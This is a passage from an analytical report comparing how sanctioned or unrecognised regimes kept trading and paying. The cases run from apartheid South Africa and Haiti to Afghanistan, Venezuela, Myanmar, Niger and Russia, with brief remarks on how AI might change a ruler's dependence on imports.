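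The terms of the standstill were mild. In 1986 the banks accepted an initial repayment of 5 per cent, or $500 million, and in 1987 they agreed that South Africa would repay only $1.5 billion of the frozen debt by June 1990. Swiss and German banks kept doing business with the country, often in secret and at higher interest rates.

Coulibaly, in *Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration*, compares the economy before, during and after the years of financial isolation:

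| Average growth per year | 1976–84 | 1985–93 | 1994–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.2% | −2.6% | 5.0% |
| Capital per worker | 3.5% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Output per worker | 2.2% | 0.8% | 3.7% |

Trade sanctions cannot explain much of the slowdown, because South Africa's exports and imports kept growing. Evenett estimates that the 1986 American law reduced American imports from South Africa by a third, so exporters must have found other customers. Foreign capital was harder to replace. Before 1985 foreigners put in about 2 per cent of national income a year more than they took out, and afterwards they took out more than they put in, by about the same amount.

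Coulibaly rules out political unrest as the cause because measures of political risk were no worse during the isolation than just before it. This is not quite convincing, because the period just before the isolation was also one of serious unrest, and the events that frightened foreign bankers may also have discouraged local investors. An IMF working paper, *Output, Employment and Financial Sanctions in South Africa* (1990), attributed the fall in investment to both political uncertainty and financial sanctions.

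The political effects were uneven. Botha lifted the state of emergency shortly before the banks agreed terms in March 1986, and imposed a wider one soon afterwards. By the 1987 talks, censorship had kept most of the violence off foreign television, and the banks apparently made no political demands. Botha resigned in 1989 after a stroke. His successor, F. W. de Klerk, released Nelson Mandela the next year, and South Africa held its first election open to all races in 1994.

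Hirsch had argued before Botha's departure that economic weakness could push the state into serious reform. Levy, in *Sanctions on South Africa*, thinks sanctions probably contributed very little to the political change, because they did limited economic damage and the change came years later. Levy gives more weight to other causes, including events in the communist bloc. The delay is not a strong objection to the role of financial pressure, since a lack of investment does more harm the longer it lasts. But the Soviet collapse removed one of the white government's main reasons for fearing majority rule, and its timing closely matches that of the change.

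### Sasol makes fuel from coal

South Africa has plenty of coal but very little crude oil. In 1950 the state founded Sasol to make liquid fuel from coal by the Fischer–Tropsch process, which German chemists had invented in the 1920s. Sasol heats coal with steam and oxygen to make a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen, then passes the gas over an iron catalyst. There the molecules combine into longer chains that a refinery can turn into petrol and diesel.

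Sasol's first plant was small. Arab oil producers embargoed South Africa in 1973, but Iran ignored the embargo and supplied about 90 per cent of the country's crude until its 1979 revolution, when it also stopped selling. By 1982 Sasol had completed two much larger plants. Officials kept production figures secret, but outsiders believed the three plants supplied about 40 per cent of the country's liquid fuel, according to Country Studies' *Energy Resources*.

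Because of the secrecy, nobody can give a firm figure for how much more this fuel cost than imported oil, but a rough estimate is possible for the second plant, which cost about $3.2 billion to build. It shares a site at Secunda with the third, and the two now produce 150,000 barrels a day, according to the South African Reserve Bank's *Running empty*. If the second plant made half of that, and interest and repayment came to 10 per cent of the building cost each year, construction added about $12 to the cost of each barrel, on top of coal, wages and repairs. Crude oil cost around $35 a barrel in 1980, so the fuel may have been competitive then, but by 1986 crude had fallen below $15.

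The state paid some of the difference. IISD's *Understanding the Role of Subsidies in South Africa's Coal-Based Liquid Fuel Sector* (2020) notes that subsidies have tended to rise when low oil prices make Sasol unprofitable. In the mid-1990s an industry representative quoted in the Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching the World South Africa's synfuel issue* said government support for the synthetic fuel industry had by then totaled 1.5 billion rand ($410 million). Refiners had received another 3.5 billion rand ($960 million) between 1985 and 1994 to compensate them for the share of petrol sales reserved for Sasol.

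The other 60 per cent of the fuel had to come from abroad. The state secretly bought embargoed crude through its Strategic Fuel Fund and paid importers a premium, which drivers covered through a fuel levy, according to Politicsweb's *BP in SA in the final decade of apartheid*. It also stored an estimated 100 million barrels in old coal mines during the 1970s, according to the CIA's *South Africa*. This stock could have replaced the country's imports of about 400,000 barrels a day for about eight months. Campaigners for the embargo claimed in 1984 that the search for secure oil was costing South Africa almost $2 billion a year, more than its defence budget.

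Sasol is the clearest example among the four countries of technology successfully replacing an embargoed import. The oil embargo made fuel expensive in South Africa but never brought the country to a halt. Sasol's success depended on outside help, however. It used foreign loans to finance its plants, and Hirsch reports that the West German government probably guaranteed credit for some of the equipment in 1979. South Africa therefore built its protection against the oil embargo while foreign lenders and engineering firms were still willing to deal with it.

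A few large plants were also easy targets. In June 1980 saboteurs from the African National Congress, the main anti-apartheid movement, blew up storage tanks at the first plant and attacked the second. Sasol could not protect the country from a loss of foreign credit either. The last plant had been running for about three years when Chase stopped renewing loans. Making fuel at home saved foreign currency, but the debts were in dollars, marks and Swiss francs, and South Africa could use its coal to repay them only if it found foreign buyers.

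South Africa has not built another plant of this kind since the embargo ended, which suggests that a country prefers to buy oil when it can do so freely. Secunda now produces 150,000 barrels a day, about a quarter of the country's daily demand, which allAfrica puts at 600,000 barrels. Imported fuel supplies more than half.

### Haiti's junta outlasts an embargo

On 30 September 1991 soldiers led by General Raoul Cédras overthrew Jean-Bertrand Aristide, Haiti's first democratically elected president, after less than eight months in office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Haiti*, the junta faced stronger sanctions than earlier Haitian coup leaders had, largely because it had removed a democratic government.

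Foreign governments continued to recognise Aristide. The United States froze the Haitian state's assets within days of the coup and let his government in exile draw on them. The Organization of American States called for a trade embargo, and the UN Security Council banned oil and arms sales to Haiti in June 1993 and almost all trade in May 1994. President Clinton reported to Congress that the United States had also stopped scheduled flights and financial transactions, blocked the American assets of people living in Haiti and revoked visas (Clinton 1994, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

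Haiti was among the countries least able to replace imports. It was the poorest country in the Americas, with no oil and little industry. Its output fell by 30 per cent between 1991 and 1995, according to Island Luminous, an online history of the country. The IMF's *Haiti* (1995) found that public finances, excluding investment and foreign grants, went from balance in 1991 to a deficit of 3.8 per cent of national income in 1994, and that public investment fell to low levels.

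The people around the junta suffered much less. Time reported that small boats brought in fuel along the coast at night and that tankers came from Venezuela and Panama. The few wealthy families that supported the junta kept their near-monopolies on goods exempt from the embargo, such as rice and cooking oil. The Moscow Times' *Sanctions Hurt Haiti But Not Rulers* described rich Haitians who had lost access to their American bank accounts and closed their export factories, but still had generators, full fuel tanks and French champagne.

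Many of these families believed that mobs would attack them if Aristide returned. In the model by Wong and colleagues, sanctioned supporters can abandon their ruler. If these families had abandoned the junta, they might have got their accounts back but put themselves in danger.

In July 1994 the Security Council authorised an invasion. On 18 September, with American paratroopers already in the air, Cédras agreed to step down in talks with a delegation led by former President Jimmy Carter. American troops landed unopposed the next day, and Aristide returned in October. The surge in imports once the embargo ended gives some idea of how much Haiti had been going without. It pushed the country's current-account deficit to 9 per cent of national income, according to the United Nations' *Economic Survey of Latin America and the Caribbean 1995-1996*.

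Island Luminous argues that the embargo weakened the Haitian state so much that its army could not prevent Aristide's return. But Haiti had only about 7,000 soldiers and could not have stopped the American army even without the embargo. More plausibly, three years of failed sanctions made it easier for Clinton to justify using force.

### Comparing the four

| | Population | Main outside help | Technology at home | Military pressure | What changed |
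|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1946–59 | About 30 million | Argentina, then the United States | State-led industry, short of machinery | Very little | Economic policy |
| Rhodesia, 1965–79 | 4.5 million, rising to 7 million | South Africa; Mozambique until 1975 | Consumer goods and small arms | Guerrilla war | Majority rule |
| South Africa, 1985–93 | More than 30 million | Swiss and German banks; oil traders | Fuel from coal; advanced arms industry | Unrest and sabotage | Majority rule |
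| Haiti, 1991–94 | About 7 million | Smugglers | Almost none | Threat of invasion | Junta left |

Size and technology made isolation easier to bear, but a ruler could survive for a few years without either. Haiti had a tiny economy and could make almost nothing its junta needed, yet the harshest embargo of the four did not remove the junta. It governed through a small army and a few rich families, who needed little fuel and food. South Africa's government had to keep a modern economy running for several million white voters, so a slow loss of investment may have worried it more than the loss of most trade worried Cédras in Haiti.

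Outside helpers seem to have mattered more. Rhodesia managed well while it had two friendly neighbours, but badly after it lost one and the other turned against it. Spain escaped isolation because the United States wanted bases there. All four regimes also found private firms willing to deal with them for a high enough price. *From Condemnation to Action?* (2026), a comparison of Rhodesia and South Africa, adds that slow and uneven enforcement gave both governments time to adapt, and that their political systems let them pass many of the costs on to African workers.

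Each of the regimes that lost power faced force or the prospect of it. Haiti is the simplest case, because the junta refused to leave for three years and then agreed when an invasion was hours away. In Rhodesia, guerrillas put much of the pressure on the government. South Africa's government began to negotiate while facing a revolt that it could suppress but not end, although it was not losing a war at home. Franco faced no comparable threat in Spain and stayed in power.

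Rhodesia's last years also suggest what an automated army would change. The government was running short of both white men to fight and spare parts for its machines. Robots would have eased the shortage of men but worsened the shortage of parts, unless Rhodesia could build and repair the robots without imports. A small country with a few thousand white engineers could not have done that in the 1970s.

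Four cases cannot establish which of these factors matters most, because there are more possible explanations than cases. No one can rerun Rhodesia's war without sanctions, or South Africa's debt crisis without the end of the Cold War. Historians can show that a shortage came before a concession, but they rely on memoirs and official papers to judge whether it caused the concession, and politicians have reasons to prefer some explanations to others.

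Famous cases also probably make rulers look more resistant to foreign pressure than they are, because a general who abandons a coup after a call from a foreign embassy leaves little for historians to study.

These histories are also a poor guide to how quickly a ruler with AI could replace imports. Sasol took 32 years after its foundation to supply about 40 per cent of South Africa's fuel. Rhodesian manufacturers took about five years to widen their range of products and never became able to make most of their own machinery. That pace depended on human engineers, builders and managers. If AI could do their work, a ruler might replace imports much faster, but these cases can't show how much faster.

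## Unrecognised governments since 2019: Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Niger

Rhodesia and Haiti had to get goods past an embargo, and more recent regimes have also had to get money past foreign banks, which check their customers far more closely than they did in the 1960s or even the 1990s. In Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro stayed in office after elections in 2018 and 2024 that international observers considered fraudulent. In Myanmar, General Min Aung Hlaing overthrew an elected government in February 2021. The Taliban, an Islamist movement, captured the Afghan capital, Kabul, in August 2021 after a twenty-year war. In Niger, General Abdourahamane Tchiani used the presidential guard to depose the president in July 2023.

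Foreign pressure on these four countries mostly hurt their populations. It sometimes limited what their rulers could do, but hardly ever removed them from power.

| | Harm to the population | Limits on the rulers | Loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | Output fell by 20 per cent; most people were short of food in the first winter | No reserves and few bank transfers, but steady tax revenue | None |
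| Venezuela | Economic collapse, which began well before 2019 | Lost gold, bank accounts and oil income | American forces seized Maduro in 2026; his allies still govern |
| Myanmar | Output fell by about 18 per cent in 2021 | Fewer arms bought through foreign banks | None |
| Niger | Power cuts and scarce goods | Budget cut by 40 per cent; missed debt payments | None |

Foreign pressure caused only part of the harm in the table. War, the pandemic and bad government also did damage, often in the same months.

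### Afghanistan's missing dollars

Development aid covered about 75 per cent of the Afghan republic's budget, according to International Crisis Group's *After the Aid Axe* (2025), and donors stopped it immediately when the republic fell. The United States also froze about $7 billion that the Afghan central bank held there. Cutting off the new regime required few new decisions, because sanctions on the Taliban were already in force and, without recognition, nobody in the regime had the credentials to withdraw money from the state's accounts in America, Europe or the Middle East.

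The shock reached ordinary people through the banks. SWI swissinfo.ch's *Why Afghanistan’s reserves remain stuck in Switzerland* describes how the central bank could no longer supply commercial banks with cash, and how Afghans who rushed to withdraw their savings found cash machines empty. The currency lost 28 per cent of its value, the economy shrank by 20 per cent, and within a few months 55 per cent of Afghans faced acute food insecurity. Nobody can say how much of this the freeze caused, because aid stopped at the same time, jobs tied to the old government and the war disappeared, and the Taliban's arrival might have set off a bank run anyway.

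Foreign banks added to the damage without orders from any government. The United States issued broad licences for trade and aid, but banks feared it might later interpret them more strictly. International banks stopped dealing with Afghanistan and refused to work with regional banks that still did. One European bank needed 40 to 50 staff to handle the legal paperwork for a single transaction. An Afghan bank spent years trying to send an American software company $3 million for updates, and finally smuggled currency to pay the bill. The Taliban could govern without those updates, but this kind of refusal would be much more serious for a ruler who depended on AI systems.

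The governments that had cut off Afghanistan's access to dollars later sent dollars as aid. In December 2021 the United Nations began flying banknotes to Kabul to pay for relief work, bringing in some $4 billion over about three years. Humanitarian aid peaked at $3.8 billion in 2022 and had fallen by more than 58 per cent by 2024. President Trump stopped American programmes early in 2025. By that year the proportion of Afghans suffering the worst food insecurity was down to 20 per cent, but International Crisis Group expected the aid cuts to push many people back into poverty.

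By November 2026 a dollar cost about 67 afghanis, according to the central bank rate shown beside Pajhwok Afghan News' *Hanif urges UNAMA to help lift sanctions, release Afghanistan’s frozen reserves* (2026). It had cost about 80 just before the takeover, so the afghani had strengthened despite the freeze. Relief money, remittances from Afghans abroad and the drug trade had helped to steady it. The freeze probably did most of its harm in the first winter, before dollars from these sources replaced the reserves held in New York.

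The Taliban could also collect taxes. World Bank monitoring reports put their revenue in the budget year to early 2023 at about 194 billion afghanis, or roughly $2.2 billion, more than half of it collected at the borders. The republic had raised about as much in its last years, from a larger economy. Importers pay duty on fuel or flour at the crossing, and no correspondent bank has to approve the payment. Foreign governments withdrew most of the money that had paid for clinics, schools and salaries under the republic, but the Taliban still had enough to pay their fighters and officials.

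### The Afghan Fund

In September 2022 the United States put half of the frozen reserves, about $3.5 billion, into the Afghan Fund in Geneva. Its four trustees are two Afghan experts, an American Treasury official and a Swiss diplomat. They must all agree, so Washington has a veto. The trustees decided not to spend the money on humanitarian aid, because central banks hold reserves to stabilise prices and exchange rates. About two and a half years later, the fund had paid out nothing and had grown to $3.9 billion, about a quarter of Afghanistan's annual output.

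One of the trustees, the economist Shah Mohammad Mehrabi, told SWI swissinfo.ch that the main reason was the Taliban's lack of recognition. No state had then recognised them. Other obstacles would remain even if the United States did so. The trustees want proof that the central bank can keep the money away from terrorists and money launderers, and its staff need training that isolation has prevented. The Taliban have twice chosen a governor under American and UN sanctions. They also reject the fund's legitimacy and demand all the money at once. In 2024, business and civil-society leaders in Afghanistan proposed a compromise in which an international audit firm would monitor every payment, but the fund did not respond publicly.

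The dispute had moved little by late 2026. In April, *Do Afghan lives matter?* (Niland, 2026) was still urging the fund to recapitalise the central bank. In June, the United States and the European Union were refusing to discuss releasing the assets, according to *Под двумя замками* (Sechkin and Kostina, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. On 25 November, the Taliban's economy minister, Din Mohammad Hanif, asked the head of the UN mission in Kabul to help get the reserves back.

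The other $3.5 billion stayed in New York, where families of people killed in the 11 September 2001 attacks have claimed it as compensation from the Taliban. In 2023 a federal judge rejected their claim. The money belongs to the Afghan state, so using it to pay the Taliban's debts would imply that the Taliban are Afghanistan's government, a decision only the US president can make. Non-recognition therefore protected the money from the Taliban's creditors as well as from the Taliban. The attorneys general of 30 US states have asked the Supreme Court to review the case, according to Ariana News' *Thirty US states seek access to Afghan assets for 9/11 victims* (2026).

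These arrangements have kept the money from the Taliban, but they also make it hard to use in bargaining. A frozen account gives a ruler a reason to concede only if someone can promise to unfreeze it afterwards. No American official could promise to release the half that was before the courts, and all four trustees must agree to release the half in Geneva. Even if the Taliban had done everything Western governments asked, they could still have waited years for the first payment.

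### What the Taliban changed

Western donors' main offer to the Taliban was economic help in return for schooling for girls. In January 2022 Taliban envoys met American and European officials in Oslo and assured them that secondary schools and universities would admit girls and women. They also discussed how the central bank might recover its money. But while still under pressure from donors, the Taliban became stricter on the policy donors cared about most, keeping secondary schools closed to girls in March and expelling women from universities in December.

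Some Taliban officials admit that Afghanistan will stay poor as long as religious leaders keep girls out of school. These officials have argued with the leadership but have not deserted it, although in theory sanctions work by turning such supporters against a ruler. The movement's leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, makes the final decisions. He lives in Kandahar, hardly ever meets foreigners and has no obvious use for a foreign bank account.

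The Taliban have been more flexible about business, promising new commercial laws, compliance with international banking rules and opportunities for women entrepreneurs. They have also made small exchanges. In March 2025 they freed George Glezmann, an American they had held for more than two years, and within days the United States withdrew its reward for information about their interior minister, Sirajuddin Haqqani.

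The largest change the Taliban made that foreigners had wanted was to ban opium poppies, in April 2022. A UN survey found that the area under cultivation fell by 95 per cent the following year. But the Taliban justified the ban on religious grounds, had imposed a similar one in 2000, and received no sanctions relief for it, so it is weak evidence that pressure worked.

Part of the reason Western governments got little from the Taliban may be that they were unclear about what they wanted. They demanded an "inclusive" government, but definitions of the word varied between governments and even within them. A senior Western official told International Crisis Group that the demand was "just a reflexive talking point". The order of events gives little sign that the Taliban would have been harsher without the pressure, although that is possible.

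### Embassies without recognition

Russia recognised the Taliban government in July 2025 and, as of November 2026, was still the only state to have done so. Many others deal with it without recognising it. The table draws on two IANS reports from that month, *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026) and *Diplomatic outreach to Taliban grows, but global recognition remains elusive* (2026).

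| Form of contact | Governments using it |
|---|---|
| Special representative for Afghanistan | Some European governments |
| Embassy for Afghanistan in another country | United States and Spain, both in Doha |
| Ambassador who lives elsewhere | Belarus, Nicaragua, Norway |
| Ambassador who has presented credentials in Kabul | China, Uzbekistan, United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Belarus |
| Acceptance of a Taliban ambassador | China, United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan, Russia |
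| Formal recognition | Russia |

China was the first country to send an ambassador to the Taliban government and the first to accept one from it. Its ambassador presented credentials in Kabul in September 2023, and President Xi Jinping accepted those of a Taliban ambassador in January 2024. Trade, security and migration have since drawn more governments into direct contact with the Taliban, while concern about women's rights holds back formal recognition, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Five years on, Taliban broadens diplomatic ties*.

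These contacts give the Taliban much of what governments use recognition for. The Washington Institute's *Five Years of Taliban Diplomacy* counted the regime's announced meetings and found that they peaked in late 2024. The Taliban have since turned to more lasting arrangements such as consulates, joint commissions and trade councils. They now meet most often with Iran. Western states' share of the meetings has fallen from about a sixth to a twentieth since 2021, and the governments that meet the Taliban most often are the least inclined to raise women's rights or terrorism. None of these governments made recognition or an exchange of ambassadors conditional on a major concession.

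The value of recognition depends on who grants it. Russia can send investors, and in November 2026 it sent a deputy prime minister to Kabul for talks on trade and investment, according to Associated Press' *Russian delegation visits Afghanistan to discuss trade and investment with the Taliban* (2026). But Russia's recognition of the Taliban does not change US control over the account in New York or the licences that make banks willing to deal with Afghanistan. The United States can also oppose the Taliban's claim to the country's UN seat.

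### What recognising Guaidó achieved

The states that rejected Maduro as Venezuela's president instead recognised Juan Guaidó, who headed the National Assembly elected in 2015. Their recognition of Guaidó kept Maduro from Venezuela's gold in London and its state accounts in the United States, and gave Guaidó's side control of Citgo, an American refining company owned by Venezuela's state oil company, PdVSA. The dispute also led the International Monetary Fund to stop dealing with Venezuela in March 2019.

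Foreign recognition did not give Guaidó control of the armed forces. On 30 April 2019 he called on the army to rise against Maduro, and very few soldiers did. Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* (2026) describes how Maduro reportedly kept the armed forces loyal by letting officers profit from drug trafficking, gold smuggling and extortion. Sanctions could block an officer's American bank account, but a place in the regime was still very valuable. Opposition legislators voted to end Guaidó's interim presidency in December 2022. The United States then recognised the National Assembly elected in 2015 as Venezuela's last democratic institution, according to Caracas Chronicles' *The US Has Recognized Delcy Rodríguez. What Now?* (2026).

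The first Trump administration imposed sanctions on PdVSA in 2019 to persuade Maduro to give up power. Venezuela's economy shrank by more than 75 per cent between 2013 and 2021, but much of the decline happened before the oil sanctions. Oil output, about 2.7 million barrels a day in 2013, had fallen by more than half by the start of 2019, mainly through mismanagement and lack of investment, though financial sanctions in 2017 may have contributed. By the end of 2024 about 7.9 million Venezuelans were living abroad as refugees or migrants.

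The pressure did lead Maduro's government to make a formal concession. In the Barbados Agreement of 2023, it agreed with the opposition on terms for a presidential election, and the United States eased its oil sanctions in return. The evidence suggests that the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, won the July 2024 election, but Maduro declared victory and stayed in office, and González fled abroad.

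### Maduro's capture and Venezuela's money

On 3 January 2026 American forces entered Venezuela, captured Maduro and took him to the United States to face drug-trafficking charges. Seven years of sanctions and non-recognition had not removed him. Non-recognition may still matter to his trial. American courts normally give a sitting head of state immunity from prosecution, but they defer to the State Department on who holds that office. They did so in the case of Manuel Noriega of Panama, whom a Florida jury convicted in 1992. In March the State Department repeated that the United States had not recognised Maduro as head of state since 23 January 2019, according to CiberCuba's *The Trump administration notifies the official recognition of Delcy Rodríguez* (2026).

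The rest of the regime largely survived. Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president with President Trump's backing, and the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, stayed in office although American prosecutors have charged him too. In July Rodríguez passed the constitution's 180-day limit on an acting presidency without setting a date for elections. Under Licht's test, a government is removed only if the ruler's coalition is defeated, so it is doubtful whether even an invasion removed Venezuela's.

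In a letter of 10 March the State Department recognised Rodríguez as "sole Head of State", but she still cannot freely spend Venezuela's oil revenue, the country's main source of income. A January order, published in the Federal Register as *Safeguarding Venezuelan Oil Revenue* (2026), shields this revenue from creditors. Under the order, the money belongs to Venezuela, but the US Treasury pays it out only on the Secretary of State's instructions. The two governments have agreed which payments to allow, and they exclude payments to Iran and China. In July Trump reportedly said that the United States had collected more than $13 billion from Venezuelan oil.

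Other Venezuelan assets are under different control:

- IMF (2026) announced on 16 April that members with a majority of the votes now dealt with Rodríguez's government. That restored access to about $4.9 billion at the Fund, and Venezuela drew on roughly $346 million of it in July, after two earthquakes had killed more than 6,100 people.
- The gold in London was still out of reach in November. In August Rodríguez's side and part of the opposition had agreed to seek its release together, to pay for rebuilding.
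- The 2015 Assembly kept its recognised legal standing over Citgo into the summer, as Caracas Chronicles reported. But a court in Delaware had approved a forced sale of Citgo's parent company in late 2025 to pay some of Venezuela's creditors.

Since January, American pressure has produced more than it did in the previous seven years. Rodríguez's government has accepted American control of oil sales, passed an amnesty law under which it released more than 800 political prisoners, and reduced its ties with Cuba and Iran. Trump had reportedly warned her that she would fare worse than Maduro if she did not cooperate. Control of the oil money probably helps, but it came with a threat that American forces had just shown they could carry out. Even so, Rodríguez has mostly made concessions that leave her in office.

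### Myanmar's billion dollars in New York

On 4 February 2021, three days after the coup in Myanmar, someone acting for the new rulers tried to move about $1 billion out of the country's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The army had already arrested economic officials and installed its own governor at the central bank, so the instruction came from the institution with the authority to give it. According to Reuters, which reported the attempt that March, the transfer faced extra checks because an international watchdog had earlier criticised Myanmar's controls on money laundering. American officials found reasons to delay it until 10 February, when President Biden signed an order that let them block it for good.

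Blocking the money worked unusually well. The junta lost it within two weeks of taking power, and the block didn't deprive Myanmar's people of anything they had been receiving. It depended on officials delaying the payment for a few days, when they had no order to refuse it. If the generals had moved the money before the coup, as Rhodesia's government did in 1965, little would have been left to block.

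Elected legislators who had escaped arrest formed a rival National Unity Government in April 2021 and asked for the money, but the United States did not give it to them or anyone else. Adhikari and Hodge argue in *Advancing “Government Recognition in Uncontested States” as a Research Agenda* that most foreign governments have avoided explicitly recognising either side while keeping ties with both. Several let the National Unity Government open offices in their capitals while keeping embassies in Yangon, some under a lower-ranking diplomat. The overthrown government's ambassador kept Myanmar's UN seat for years. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations stopped inviting Min Aung Hlaing to its summits but continued to deal with his officials.

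Foreign ministries find ambiguity about recognition convenient because it lets them help their own citizens and deliver aid without taking sides. Adhikari and Hodge show that people in Myanmar do not see this ambiguity as neutral. Each side presents meetings and protocol as evidence that the world accepts it, and citizens campaign against gestures that seem to favour their opponents. A photograph with a foreign minister can therefore help a ruler even if it has no legal effect.

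Myanmar's economy shrank by about 18 per cent in the year to September 2021, according to the World Bank. Strikes, army violence and the pandemic can account for much of that, since most Western sanctions in the first year targeted individuals and army-owned companies. Later measures covered the banks the junta used to pay for imports. Tom Andrews, the UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar, found that the military bought about $253 million worth of weapons and related supplies through the international banking system in the year to March 2024, a third less than the year before. Purchases from companies in Singapore fell by about 90 per cent after its government investigated them. Part of that trade moved to Thailand, where purchases doubled, but the cooperation of one financial centre still made a real difference.

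Armed opponents limited Myanmar's junta far more than financial restrictions did. A study for the BBC estimated in late 2024 that the army fully controlled only 21 per cent of the country. China then pressed rebel groups near its border to stop fighting, and in 2025 one of them handed back Lashio, the largest town the army had lost.

Myanmar's junta held elections in stages from 28 December 2025 to late January 2026. It had already dissolved the party of Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader it overthrew, and dozens of townships did not vote. The army's party won easily, and the constitution reserves a quarter of the seats for officers in any case. The vote lets foreign governments deal with the generals' side as an elected government without taking a position on the coup. The National Unity Government's legal position is also awkward, because its claim rests on the 2020 election, which was held under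 a constitution that its supporters have since declared void.

### Niger and its shared central bank

Niger's junta was more exposed to financial pressure than the other three governments. Niger uses the CFA franc, which a central bank in Dakar, Senegal, issues for eight West African countries. Tchiani therefore could not print money to pay soldiers, and Niger's neighbours controlled even the government's account.

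Niger's neighbours responded to the coup within days. On 30 July 2023 the regional bloc ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Niger, stopped trade and payments, and froze the state's assets in the region's central banks. It threatened to use force if the junta did not restore President Mohamed Bazoum within a week. Nigeria cut off its electricity exports to Niger, which had provided about 70 per cent of the country's power. Western donors, who had been expected to help fund a large part of the budget, suspended much of their aid.

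The financial measures worked as designed. Niger could not use its account or sell new bonds on the regional market, so by February 2024 it had missed about half a billion dollars in debt payments. In October 2023 the junta cut that year's budget by 40 per cent. People in Niamey, the capital, went through long power cuts, and lorries carrying food and medicine waited at the closed border with Benin.

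Tchiani stayed in power and kept Bazoum prisoner. ECOWAS let its deadline pass without invading. Mali and Burkina Faso, which also had military governments, warned that they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war, and they kept their borders with Niger open. The ECOWAS border closure also hurt traders in northern Nigeria and the port in Benin. In January 2024 the three juntas announced that they would leave ECOWAS. Four weeks later ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions on humanitarian grounds, without getting Bazoum's release or a date for elections.

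The three governments kept the CFA franc when they left the bloc. Either they valued the currency more than they feared another freeze, or they could not replace it quickly. Niger paid off its arrears over the following months, and China's state oil company lent it $400 million against future oil deliveries. Niger's economy grew by more than 8 per cent in 2024, helped by a new export pipeline. In March 2025 Tchiani took the oath as president for another five years.

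Goemans and Marinov found that in the 1990s, coup leaders were more likely to hold elections in countries that depended heavily on aid. Niger also depended heavily on aid, but Tchiani held no elections after his coup. One case cannot overturn their result, but Tchiani had friendly juntas on two borders and a Chinese company ready to lend, advantages that few coup leaders had in 1995.

In neighbouring Benin, by contrast, soldiers tried to seize power on 7 December 2025, but loyal troops defeated them the same day with help from Nigerian aircraft. The plotters never controlled the state, so other governments did not have to decide whether to recognise them.

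### Soldiers who did not desert

Foreign financial pressure did not split the army's leadership in any of the four countries. Several thousand soldiers and police officers deserted in Myanmar, but they were mostly junior, and they left because of the coup and the killing of protesters. Maduro's generals kept him in office until a foreign army intervened, and the Taliban's ministers complained but stayed in the government.

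Foreign governments would therefore have lost little leverage in these four cases if the rulers had had automated armies, but the comparison leaves out coups that fail quickly, such as the one in Benin.

Control of money had more visible effects, which depended on what the rulers needed to buy. Tchiani had to cut Niger's budget, and Myanmar's generals bought fewer weapons. But the Taliban had fought for twenty years without a central bank and needed little that foreigners could withhold.

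## How Russia, Iran and North Korea kept trading and paying

Russia, Iran and North Korea hold seats at the United Nations, and hardly any government disputes who rules them. But Western governments have shut them out of much of the world's finance and trade, so they show how such losses affect a ruler who keeps recognition. All three also have long-established armies and police forces, which someone who has just seized power might lack. How they earn money and make payments is therefore better evidence about a usurper than their survival is.

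### Russia's frozen reserves

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, its central bank had about $640 billion in reserves. Within days, the European Union and its partners banned all transactions related to managing them, according to the EU diplomatic service's *Immobilised Russian assets*. Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026) puts the frozen part at about €260 billion ($300 billion). About €210 billion of that is in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for other institutions. Russia kept control of the rest, mainly gold stored at home and Chinese yuan.

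The rouble lost about a third of its value in two weeks. The central bank raised its interest rate to 20 per cent, and the government ordered exporters to sell most of their foreign currency. By the end of April the rouble was back above its pre-war level.

Russia could recover because a country pays for most of its imports with what it currently earns from exports, and nobody had frozen those earnings. In the third quarter of 2022, Russia earned $153 billion from exports and spent $85 billion on imports, according to *Russia's current account surplus contracted in the third quarter of this year* (2022), a review by BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute. At that rate, the surplus would add up to the amount of the frozen reserves in about 13 months. European customers were still buying Russian oil and gas, at prices the war had pushed up.

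Trade has become less profitable since then, but it still matters more than the reserves. The export and import figures below come from the Bank of Russia's *Russia's Balance of Payments* (2026), and the last two rows are rough estimates.

| | Amount | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reserves | $300 billion | Once |
| Goods exports, 2025 | $419 billion | Each year |
| Goods imports, 2025 | $303 billion | Each year |
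| Loss from selling crude oil at a discount | About $41 billion | Each year |
| Interest lost on the frozen reserves | About $7 billion | Each year |

BOFIT's *Higher oil prices boost Russia’s export earnings, but fiscal deficit widens* (2026) reports that Russia exported about 7 million barrels of oil a day in July 2026. Refined products made up 1.4 million of these and crude the other 5.6 million. BOFIT (2026) also finds that Russian crude sold for about $20 a barrel less than comparable grades over the past year. At 5.6 million barrels a day, that discount comes to $41 billion a year. For the lost interest, Belga's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark* reports that the money at Euroclear earned €1.13 billion in a quarter, or about 2.3 per cent a year.

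A government that is saving its reserves loses only the interest when other governments freeze them. On these figures, the oil discount costs Russia about six times as much. That estimate may be too high, because July was unusual (Ukrainian drones had damaged refineries, which left more crude to export) and because traders with Russian owners may keep some of the discount. But even half the estimate would be about three times the lost interest.

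Reserves matter more when exports fall. Russia's current-account surplus, which also counts services and investment income, was $41 billion in 2025, so a fall of about a tenth in goods exports would have wiped it out. A freeze on reserves would also hurt a ruler who had to make several years' purchases at once, perhaps to replace an army with robots.

The EU's ban on returning the money will be hard to lift. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) keeps the ban in place until Russia ends the war, pays Ukraine enough reparations to rebuild without burdening the EU, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. These terms make the money almost useless for bargaining over smaller concessions.

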